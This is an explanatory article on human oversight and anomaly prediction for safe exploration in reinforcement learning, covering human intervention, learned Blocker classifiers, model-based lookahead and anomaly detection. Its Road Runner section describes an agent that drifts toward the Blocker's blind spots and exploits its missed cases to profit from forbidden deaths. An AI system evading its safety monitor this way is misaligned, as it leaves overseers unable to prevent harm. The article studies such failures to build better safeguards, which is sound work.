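# Human intervention and anomaly prediction for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

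## Exploration, catastrophe and the human overseer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to learn through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In a video game, exploration takes little more than computing time. A machine that learns in a street, a hospital or a warehouse may hurt someone or break something irreplaceable while it explores. One remedy is to put a person, the overseer, into the training loop, with the power to stop or replace an action before it takes effect. Since no one can watch every step of a long training run, a model that predicts anomalies (departures from some record of correct behaviour) can decide when the overseer is needed. Rajendran, Espinoza, Delaborde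 and Mraidha proposed combining human intervention with anomaly prediction for autonomous driving in a 2022 position paper. Experiments with human intervention go back at least to 2017.

Suppose a delivery robot with wheels, a camera and a charging dock has to learn its way around an office building, where it carries parcels from the mailroom to people's desks. On the second floor, the corridor ends at the top of a staircase, with no door in between. The robot has no map and no built-in knowledge of stairs.

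### States, actions and rewards

The robot's *state* describes its situation at a given moment, such as its position, speed, camera picture and battery charge. An *action* is a command to the wheels, such as forward, left, right or stop. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that might be +10 for a delivered parcel, with a small deduction for every second. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The robot learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over the long run.

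The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, write as a tuple:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery worth 10 points a hundred steps ahead counts for about 3.7 points now. "Markov" refers to the assumption, described in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, that the next state depends on the present state and action but not on anything earlier.

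Rewards are immediate, and a good action may pay only later. The *value function* therefore gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Driving to the dock earns nothing, yet it has a high value when the battery is low.

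The agent has no direct access to $\mathcal{T}$ or $\mathcal{R}$. It observes one sample at a time, consisting of a state, the action taken there, the resulting reward and the next state. A *model-free* agent adjusts its policy or value estimates directly from these samples. A *model-based* agent uses them to build a model of the environment, which it can use to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

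Either kind must divide its time between actions that have earned reward so far and actions that might earn more, commonly by choosing some share of its actions at random. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Space Invaders with an exploration rate that stayed at 100% for the first 25,000 steps, fell steadily to 1% by step 1,250,000 and remained there until training ended at 2.5 million. The agent therefore took about 12,500 random actions after the rate reached 1%. Random actions do no harm in Space Invaders, but a robot that sends a random command to its wheels beside a staircase could fall.

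### Why trial and error needs a first error

The difficulty goes deeper than the random commands, and it is worth taking premise by premise.

1. A model-free agent changes its estimate of an action only in response to rewards it has received.
2. Without prior knowledge its estimates at the start are arbitrary. Nothing in them sets "forward" at the top of the stairs apart from "forward" anywhere else.
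3. Experience with one action alters the estimate of another only so far as the agent's learning machinery, usually a neural network, treats the two as similar.
4. To learn the task at all, the agent must take actions that it has not taken before.

The agent will therefore avoid a disastrous action only after it has tried that action or one like it. Saunders and colleagues made this argument about model-free agents in general, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) repeats it for robots. Even a heavy penalty, such as −1,000 for falling down the stairs, cannot prevent the first fall, because the agent receives it only after the robot has fallen. The robot is also unlikely to avoid a fall by chance over a long period of training. If exploration sends it over the edge with a probability of one in 100,000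 at each step, its chance of getting through a million steps without a fall is $(1-0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

One objection to the third premise is that a robot that has bumped down off a low door sill, with little damage, might generalise from the sill to the stairs. But the designer finds out only afterwards whether the network treats the two as alike. A better objection is that the argument covers only model-free agents without prior knowledge. Saunders and colleagues grant that a model-based agent could learn enough from safe regions to recognise a danger it has never met, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. This seems right in principle, though the model would have to be accurate exactly where the agent has no data. Safe learning is therefore still possible, but the knowledge of what to avoid has to come from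 somewhere other than the agent's own unguarded trials.

Most reinforcement learning theory rules out this problem by assumption. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lists the usual assumptions: rewards are bounded, the environment resets after every episode, or the agent can reach any state from any other. Under any of these, an agent can try everything, since later gains will make up for early losses. The last two assumptions fail for a robot that has broken in a fall down the stairs, because it cannot start another episode or drive back to the corridor. In fully general environments, an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own, which is why *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relies on outside guidance.

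### Simulation and imitation

Training in simulation lets an agent make its first errors where they harm nobody. A simulated robot can fall down simulated stairs a thousand times before engineers copy its policy into the real machine. But Saunders and colleagues objected that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, particularly how they change their strategy in response to the machine, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Eight years later, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, still gave complex human behaviour, along with noise in camera images, as a reason for training robots in the real world.

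Simulation can still help. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from old data. The agent then explores the real environment until a pessimistic estimate of the accumulated harm reaches a fixed budget, at which point the cautious policy takes over. They prove that with high probability the safety constraint holds in every episode. In the simulator version, this requires someone to supply a bound on how far the simulator departs from reality, and a starting policy that is safe in every environment within that bound. The constraint also limits the *expected* total harm, which for any budget above zero is weaker than a guarantee that the robot will never go down the stairs.

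Imitation learning instead starts with recordings of a person driving the robot round the building, and fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and action. This is much safer than starting with a random policy. But a careful driver keeps well away from the stairs, so the recordings don't show how to back away from the edge. A policy that drifts a little off course enters states for which it has no data, makes more errors there, and drifts farther, a problem known as *compounding error*. Saunders and colleagues add that subsequent reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour into a policy that had none, and they conclude that imitation is a good start but not a sufficient safeguard.

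Peng and colleagues tested two policies on a real four-wheeled delivery robot in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. One was trained by imitation alone, and the other with a person who took over the controls whenever the robot was about to go wrong. Both received about the same amount of human demonstration data. The policy trained with interventions succeeded in 100% of trials in the empty corridor, compared with 25% for the imitating policy. Its success rate was 85% compared with 50% past fixed obstacles, 90% compared with 45% past a walking person, and 100% compared with 60% in an emergency stop. Its training took about seven minutes of human supervision. The imitating policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. This fits an explanation in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) that demonstrations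 may cover only the states along a normal route, whereas a supervised learner can wander off that route and collect data on how to return. However, there were only twenty trials per task, and the two policies also differed in their learning algorithm, so better coverage of states may not account for the whole gap. The figures also measure success after training rather than collisions during it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

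Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A *catastrophe* is therefore an outcome that the overseer will not accept even once, such as a learner car hitting a pedestrian or the delivery robot falling on somebody. The overseer can tolerate lesser failures, such as the car driving slowly or the robot taking wrong turns and arriving late for a month.

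A catastrophe differs in kind from an ordinary error, and a single reward number does not capture the difference. Suppose that a fall carries a penalty of 1,000 points, that a short cut past the stairs earns 1 point per trip, and that the short cut leads to a fall once in 2,000 trips. The expected loss is half a point per trip, which is less than the gain, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. This choice is correct under the agent's reward function but violates the overseer's requirement that the agent never fall.

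Liaw and Plaut instead define a catastrophe as an irreparable error. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but an overseer may forbid an action whose effects could be repaired, or may let the robot crush a cardboard box without knowing that its contents are irreplaceable. Leaving the definition to the overseer avoids the need for a formal list of disasters, which would be long for a building full of people, but it limits protection to the dangers the overseer knows about.

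How early the overseer must act depends on the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if changing course just before it happens is enough to prevent it. For example, if a robot is moving slowly towards the stairs and can stop immediately, the overseer can replace its last "forward" action with "stop". Their example of a *non-local* catastrophe is losing a point in Pong, the video game in which two paddles return a ball. Just before the ball goes past, the paddle is often too far away to reach it, and the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

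Whether a fall down a staircase is locally avoidable depends on the robot's speed, its braking and how often it chooses an action. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 metres to stop. If it chooses a new action every fifth of a second, it covers 0.3 metres per action, so a stop command on the last step before the edge comes too late. To prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, the overseer only needs to recognise that one is imminent and have a safe action ready. Preventing a non-local one requires a much better understanding of where the present course leads. Saunders and colleagues confined their experiments to locally avoidable catastrophes and expected their method to be more useful for these, though they noted that driving involves both kinds.

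### Intervention and other human input

People can teach a learning agent in several ways, and most of them leave the current action alone. With *demonstrations* a person performs the task and the agent copies. With *preferences* a person looks at two pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. With *rewards*, or evaluation, a person scores what the agent has done. An *intervention* changes what the agent does while it is doing it. In the description given by *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), the person watches as a supervisor and overrides the agent's actions when necessary, to keep it out of catastrophic states. An intervention may take the form of *blocking*, in which the overseer stops a single proposed action and sends a safe one in its place, or of a *takeover*, in which the overseer steers for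 a while and then hands back control. Peng and colleagues write the resulting behaviour as a switch between two policies:

$$\pi_b(\cdot\mid s) = (1 - I(s))\,\pi_n(\cdot\mid s) + I(s)\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$$

where $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_h$ the human's, and $I(s)$ equals 1 when the human intervenes in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

Safety during training depends on when the human's input arrives. A preference or a score for the fall down the stairs arrives after the robot has fallen, and Peng and colleagues chose interventions over after-the-fact feedback for the sake of safety. Gu and colleagues mention work in which people judge hypothetical behaviour that the agent has only proposed, and such a judgement can come in time. But it shapes the agent's later choices, and if the agent still chooses wrongly, only an intervention stops the command from reaching the wheels.

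The switch is only as good as $I(s)$, which can be wrong in two ways. A *false negative* is a dangerous action or state that the overseer, or an automatic detector in their place, lets through. A *false positive* is a harmless one that they flag or block. False positives waste time, and enough of them will keep the agent from practising its task. A false negative at the stairs is the catastrophe itself. Danger is also rare, which makes the two errors hard to balance. Suppose 100 steps in 100,000 are dangerous, and a detector misjudges 1% of the dangerous steps and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 999 false alarms and miss one dangerous step, which is one too many by the overseer's definition. Making the detector more sensitive would produce more false alarms for somebody to answer, and Gu and colleagues already call the human labour needed for complex real-world tasks prohibitive.

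That leaves three questions for anyone who wants to train the robot in the building itself. How can an overseer stop an action after the agent chooses it but before the wheels turn? What should alert the overseer, if nobody is watching every step? How much attention does oversight take, and how often does the overseer fail to notice that the robot is heading for the stairs?

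## Blocking an action before it takes effect

An overseer can block a command the agent has chosen only if something intercepts it before it takes effect. In the delivery robot, this could be a small program between the agent and the wheels that holds each command until the overseer approves it or replaces it with a safer one. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calls such an intermediary a *protocol program*. It controls the actions sent to the environment and the states and rewards returned to the agent. Because it treats the agent as a black box, it works with any learning algorithm. However, the agent cannot ask the overseer questions, and the overseer cannot tailor advice to what the agent has already learned.

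In their example, an agent moves on a grid with lava pits, where reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and entering lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program sends nothing to the environment. Instead, it signals to the agent that it stayed on the same square and received a reward of −200 or less. The program also stores the state-action pair in a table so it can block the same move without the overseer next time. The overseer can leave after blocking every catastrophic action once.

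The overseer may know only roughly how good each action is. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and suppose that the overseer's estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ is never wrong by more than $\beta$. Abel and colleagues let the agent use only the actions in the set

$$H(s) = \left\{a : Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta\right\}$$

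The best action always stays in this set, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too high. By the same arithmetic, any action in the set is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one. If a fall down the stairs loses the agent 1,000 points, the rule will always block it when the estimates are accurate to within 200 points, but may not when they are accurate only to within 300. The paper states the bound for the agent's whole policy, but the proof covers one action followed by optimal play. An agent that makes a small mistake at every step can lose far more in total.

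No person took part in the experiments. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, a program blocked any action that would push the paddle over a speed limit. An agent without this protection performed almost as well by the end of 400,000 actions, but its total score over that period was about five times worse. This shows that blocking actions can work with an unmodified learning algorithm, but not that a person could do the blocking.

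A table of forbidden moves is also useless to a robot with a camera, because the camera never records exactly the same image twice. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions. Two of them, Stuhlmüller and Evans, built such a classifier with Saunders and Sastry later in 2017, this time with people doing the blocking.

### From the overseer to the Blocker

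Saunders and colleagues called their scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, or HIRL. It runs as follows:

1. The overseer watches the current state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent proposes.
2. If the overseer judges the action catastrophic in that state, they send a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead. The agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward that $a^*$ earned.
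3. The program stores every pair $(s,a)$, with a label that records whether the overseer blocked it.
4. The researchers pause the training and use these labels to train a *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions.
5. They set a threshold for the Blocker's output, a number between 0 and 1. The Blocker will stop any action that scores above the threshold.
6. The Blocker takes over from the person and stays in place for as long as the agent runs.

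Because false negatives are much more harmful than false positives, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This protects against false negatives in situations like those in the labelled data, but may not in situations that look different.

The Blocker, a neural network designed for images, received the game picture and the proposed action. In principle it could also have learned which safe action to substitute, but the researchers used simple rules for that. They saw no sign that the substitutions harmed the agents' learning.

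The scheme works only where the environment is slow enough for a person to react. A video game can run at reduced speed while a person oversees the agent, and a robot at the top of a staircase can wait for approval before each movement. A car on a motorway moves too fast for a person to approve each action.

### Results in three Atari games

Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers designated certain events as catastrophic. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, acted as overseers. Human oversight lasted 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

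| Game | Event declared catastrophic | What happened to a blocked action | Result under HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" replaced it | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without "fire" replaced it | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

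Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The two clean results are therefore real achievements, and the agents also learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. That still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in a run of 16 million frames, so the scheme failed in this game by the standard of zero catastrophes. The three-page version that Saunders and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders, which makes the scheme look more successful than it does in the full paper.

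The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one that had supplied its training data. The researchers tested it on agents with different network designs, on one with a different learning algorithm, and on one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in every test, and the agents still mastered the game. A company with several delivery robots might likewise train one Blocker for the staircase and use it on all of them. However, the forbidden zone in Pong is a very simple danger, since it depends only on the paddle's height.

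In Space Invaders, the overseer's interventions made some training examples hard to collect. Once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer could not label shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right instead. An overseer's interventions therefore change which dangers appear in the Blocker's training data, and an agent that has learned to avoid one danger may provide few examples of others.

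### Penalty without blocking

Blocking would be unnecessary if an agent could learn from a few severe penalties and then behave safely. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a second kind of agent. At first, a person blocked all its catastrophic actions, as in HIRL. Later, these actions went ahead and the agent received only the penalty. The penalty exceeded the best total score for an episode by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so the agent could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

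The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they kept causing some, at a rate that did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. There were two plausible explanations. The Pong agent chose its actions at random according to probabilities, so it might occasionally pick a bad action to which it had correctly given a very low probability. Or it might have forgotten that the action was bad. To distinguish between them, the researchers tested the HIRL agent for Pong, whose catastrophic attempts the Blocker stopped and counted. They removed the randomness by always taking the most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each update to the network, to zero.

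| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning raised the rate. Stopping the learning lowered the rate whether or not the agent chose at random. The continued updates must therefore have been bringing back an action that the agent had already learned to avoid. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3.

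The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it is no longer penalised there. Later updates, all based on safe play, can then change the network's output for the zone, with no new penalties to correct it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had described the same cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). In one of their test problems, a player on a slope earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stay on the slope, but with further training it drifted into always moving up, and fell.

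Lipton and colleagues added a "fear model", which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. They lowered the agent's learning target in proportion to that estimate. To keep the fear model from forgetting dangerous states, they stored examples of them permanently and drew half of every training batch from those examples. On the slope, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, such agents scored higher than ordinary ones but died about as often. Because the fear model learns from catastrophes the agent has already caused, it can prevent repeats but not the first catastrophe.

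A Blocker avoids both problems. It is trained on actions that the overseer stopped in time. After training ends, nothing the agent does can make it forget what it learned, but it also cannot learn anything new, which became a problem in Road Runner.

### An agent that searches for the Blocker's mistakes

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running away from a coyote. Dying at the right moment on level 1 sends the player back to repeat part of that level, where points are easier to earn than on level 2. Reinforcement learning agents often learn to die on level 1 for this reason. A Blocker that prevented every death on level 1 would make this strategy impossible.

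The first full attempt by Saunders and colleagues seemed to work for most of the run. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new way to profit from dying. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks unlike the others in the game, which the researchers presume is why the Blocker failed to stop the agent. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in other positions.

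The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames. A Blocker trained on the corrected data cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So a few careless decisions by an overseer can remain harmless for millions of frames before an agent learns to exploit them.

This failure differs from ordinary test error. Before a Blocker takes over, the researchers check it on labelled examples held back from its training. For an agent with policy $\pi$, the quantity that matters is the share of its catastrophic proposals that the Blocker $B$ lets through:

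$$\text{FN}(\pi) = \Pr_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\,B \text{ allows } (s,a) \;\big|\; (s,a) \text{ is catastrophic}\,\big]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that this policy produces. The check estimates $\text{FN}$ for the agent as it behaved during human oversight, but $d_\pi$ changes as the agent continues to learn. Abel and colleagues had already warned that this *distribution shift* violates the usual assumption behind a classifier's test score, which is that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones.

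Some of this shift has harmless causes, such as a more skilful agent reaching parts of the game that a beginner never sees, or an agent with another learning algorithm making different mistakes. In Road Runner, though, training pushed the agent towards the Blocker's errors. Suppose that a Blocker misses one way of dying in a thousand. The agent is penalised for the other 999 but receives the extra points for the one that the Blocker misses. Reinforcement learning makes penalised behaviour rarer and rewarded behaviour more common, so the agent will come to die almost exclusively in that one way. The false negative rate then rises from 0.1% towards 100%, although the Blocker hasn't changed.

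This can happen without the agent knowing about the Blocker. The agent finds the gap through random exploration and stays there because of the reward, which Saunders and colleagues describe as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that cause a classifier to fail. The search succeeds only if there is a gap and the agent has a reason to go through it. In ordinary Pong the forbidden zone offers no reward, so an agent has little reason to look for a gap. The agent that the researchers had trained to seek the zone tried to enter it but found no gap.

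A dangerous short cut past the stairs would put the delivery robot under constant pressure to find cases that the held-out data left out, so a high score on that data would offer little reassurance. The researchers suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. This would help with gradual shift, but somebody would still have to be watching when the agent found a gap, which took 16 million frames in Road Runner.

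### Looking ahead with a learned model

The Blocker also judged only one action at a time. Even with correct labels, this is not enough to prevent non-local catastrophes, which can become unavoidable several actions before they happen. The overseer could block earlier, but would then have to judge by eye, for example, a vehicle's braking distance. Two later projects instead combined a Blocker with a learned model of the environment.

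Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, use the model mainly to save time. Their system explores at random for 50 episodes to train the model, then plans with *model predictive control* for the next 150. It generates random sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the reward of each, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Successful episodes from this stage give an ordinary model-free agent its starting policy, and the agent trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker does so from then on.

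The system was tested in two small grid worlds, one with fire squares and one with an island surrounded by water. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training, with and without the Blocker.

| Agent | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination did best, but its 22 catastrophes are surprising, since a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the hybrid system's experience had caught 100% of the unsafe actions in held-out data from the island. A Blocker trained on the model-free agent's experience had caught 96%, yet adding a Blocker reduced that agent's catastrophes only from 188 to 157. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a Blocker may fail in states the agent has not met before. Their figures suggest that a test score can be a poor guide to safety during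 training, even in a tiny world with no hidden reward for dying.

The paper also claims that the hybrid system produces better Blockers. Averaged over four sizes of training set, their accuracy was higher, at 88% compared with 69% for the model-free system. But the important measure for safety is the share of unsafe actions caught, which averaged 98% for the hybrid system and 98.5% for the model-free one, contrary to what the text claims. The gain in accuracy came from fewer false positives. The learned model may have contributed little to this gain, since the paper's schedule places the person's 25 episodes within the period of random exploration. The system also did not tackle non-local catastrophes, since an agent that moves one square at a time can always avoid the water by changing its last move.

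Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, took on non-local catastrophes directly with a system called MBHI, published in conference proceedings in 2022. Before each action, MBHI simulates the next $C$ steps that the agent would take under its current policy. It uses four environment models and four Blockers, each trained separately. Every Blocker scores every predicted step, and the system takes the average score at the worst step:

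$$p = \max_{1\le c\le C}\; \frac{1}{N_B N_T}\sum_{i=1}^{N_B}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T} \hat{B}_i\big(s^{\,j}_{c-1},\, \pi(s^{\,j}_{c-1}),\, s^{\,j}_{c}\big)$$

where $\hat{B}_i$ is the $i$-th Blocker, $s^{\,j}_c$ is the state that the $j$-th model predicts after $c$ steps, and $N_B$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of Blockers and models. If $p$ reaches a threshold, a planner replaces the agent's action with the first step of a sequence that it predicts to be safe. The robot would therefore brake well before the stairs. It would not brake if its own policy was about to turn away in time, because the simulation follows that policy.

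Xu and colleagues tested the effect of looking ahead by comparing MBHI with a version of HIRL that used the same Blockers and planner but didn't look ahead. In two of the tasks, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the first, the puck can stop within a single step, which makes the catastrophe locally avoidable. In the second, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop. MBHI looked one step ahead in the first task and ten in the second, and came close to zero catastrophes in both. HIRL worked in the first but failed in the second. It also failed in three harder tasks, one with a jointed arm and two with a simulated four-legged robot, where MBHI did better. Each result comes from five runs.

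Looking further ahead than necessary added little safety, as the puck's physics would suggest. From top speed, its braking distance is $0.025^2/(2\times 0.002)$, or about 0.16 units, which it covers in little more than six steps if it doesn't brake. A ten-step lookahead therefore already leaves a margin. But whoever chooses the number of steps has to know the braking distance, and Xu and colleagues list this dependence on knowledge of the task among the method's limits.

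Looking ahead also makes the overseer's work easier, because the models predict which earlier actions lead to the obstacle and the overseer has to label only the obstacle itself. Each label took about a tenth of a second, and labelling took three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the four-legged robot. To collect enough examples, however, the researchers hid the penalty for collisions from the agent, so that it would not learn to avoid them too quickly, and started some episodes close to the obstacle. This is acceptable in a simulator, but with a real robot the overseer would have to intercept those collisions, which the researchers mention as a possibility but did not try.

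Two features of MBHI could be a problem for the delivery robot. First, the environment models need data before they can predict anything, and the system collects its first 100,000 frames with random actions. The look-ahead is therefore missing when the agent is most likely to do something dangerous. Second, the threshold for blocking an action is high, at 0.96 or 0.99 depending on the task. If three of the four Blockers gave a catastrophe a probability of 1 and the fourth gave it 0, the average would be 0.75 and the action would go through. Blockers are most likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations, where a cautious system would stop.

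### What later work kept

These experiments are early work in the field. Agents in 2017 needed millions of frames to learn a simple game, and no experiment with a Blocker involved a physical machine. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to more complex environments because it would require too much human time.

Robot learning kept the human override and the idea of treating each intervention as data, but the robot experiments described here did not replace the person with a fixed Blocker. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) used a simulated drone-landing task in which a person took the joystick whenever the drone went wrong, and the drone's policy trained directly on the corrections. On average, this method needed 32% less data than demonstrations alone to reach the same performance.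 The delivery robot that Peng and colleagues trained in 2025 also had a person at the controls throughout training.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to imitate the overseer, but uses it to shape the policy rather than to block actions. While a robot arm with a many-jointed hand was being trained, an operator could take over by pressing a foot pedal. The model learns from the pedal data to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step, and the policy receives a penalty for heading into states where a takeover is predicted. If the model misses a state that calls for a takeover, the operator can still take over.

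The robot picked up a Lego piece without help in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for a similar system without such a model. In a drawer-pulling task, the operator was in control for 1.8% of steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the other system. Setting the penalty for predicted takeovers to zero slowed progress in both tasks, which suggests that the prediction itself was useful. However, each method had only one training run per task, and the single operator knew which method was running. Yin and colleagues also note that the model learns the operator's habits as well as their judgement of danger, so it might need recalibrating for a more cautious operator.

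In their 2017 paper, Saunders and colleagues also suggested keeping the human overseer but calling on them less often. The overseer could take a break while the agent stayed in familiar territory and return when the agent was about to enter a new room. They proposed anomaly detection as one way to recognise unfamiliar states. Where the environment can wait, the detector could hold the action until the overseer had time to look at it. But for every new kind of catastrophe, they required the system either to block the action itself or to make sure that a person is watching. A detector that misses an unfamiliar danger is therefore no safer than a Blocker that lets it through.

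## What counts as an anomaly

A detector that calls the overseer in unfamiliar situations needs a record of what is familiar, called the *reference set*. An *anomaly* is a state or sequence that departs from this set. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) defines something in a vehicle's surroundings as anomalous if its representation has a low likelihood under the distribution of the training data. Whether a scene is anomalous therefore depends on what the training data contains. For example, snow is an anomaly for a car trained only in summer, but not for one trained through a snowy winter.

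The choice of reference set determines what raises an alarm. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza et al., 2022) starts with historical data or human demonstrations, from which a person can pick out the errors. Suppose the delivery robot has stopped thirty times with one wheel over the top step. The next such near-fall will look normal if the reference set contains everything the robot has recorded, but it will still be an anomaly if the set contains only recordings that a person has judged correct.

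### Familiar dangers and harmless surprises

Anomalies are easily confused with novelty and model uncertainty. *Novelty* depends on everything the agent has met so far, so a near-fall can remain an anomaly long after it has stopped being new. *Model uncertainty* concerns a prediction. Bogdoll distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no amount of data can remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A model can be uncertain even in a familiar state. For example, a robot that has seen people turn both left and right at a junction a thousand times still cannot know which way the next person will turn.

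A model can also be confident in an unfamiliar state. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, warn that uncertainty measures cannot detect errors that a model makes with confidence. A network trained on daytime pictures of traffic lights may be confidently wrong about a picture taken at night.

Low expected reward is also different from unfamiliarity. A robot with a nearly flat battery at the far end of the building can expect little reward, even if it has been there often. An unexplored shortcut may lead to high reward.

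Danger is the contrast that matters most for safe exploration:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The corridor outside the mailroom on an ordinary morning | The top of the staircase, which the robot passes on every delivery |
| Unfamiliar | The same corridor after painters have turned its grey walls white | A corridor where an electrician has left a floor hatch open |

Bogdoll describes a taxonomy of driving scenarios by Breitenstein and colleagues that names three of these cells. A *risky* scenario follows a known pattern but could end in a collision. A *novel* scenario follows an unknown pattern but could not end in one. An *anomalous* scenario follows an unknown pattern and is likely to end in a collision. Bogdoll's own definition of an anomaly is broader and also covers the white walls.

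An alarm based only on how familiar the view is would go off at the white walls but not at the staircase. Scoring pairs of states and actions could catch the command "forward" at the top of the stairs, because a careful driver never gave it there. But such a score would also flag every harmless command that the driver never happened to give, such as a left turn into the kitchen.

Familiar situations can also be hazardous when the agent's own software fails in them. Bogdoll compared two models that had learned in different ways to tell moving objects from stationary ones in laser scans of real streets. Their disagreements revealed systematic failures, most often in situations that seemed normal.

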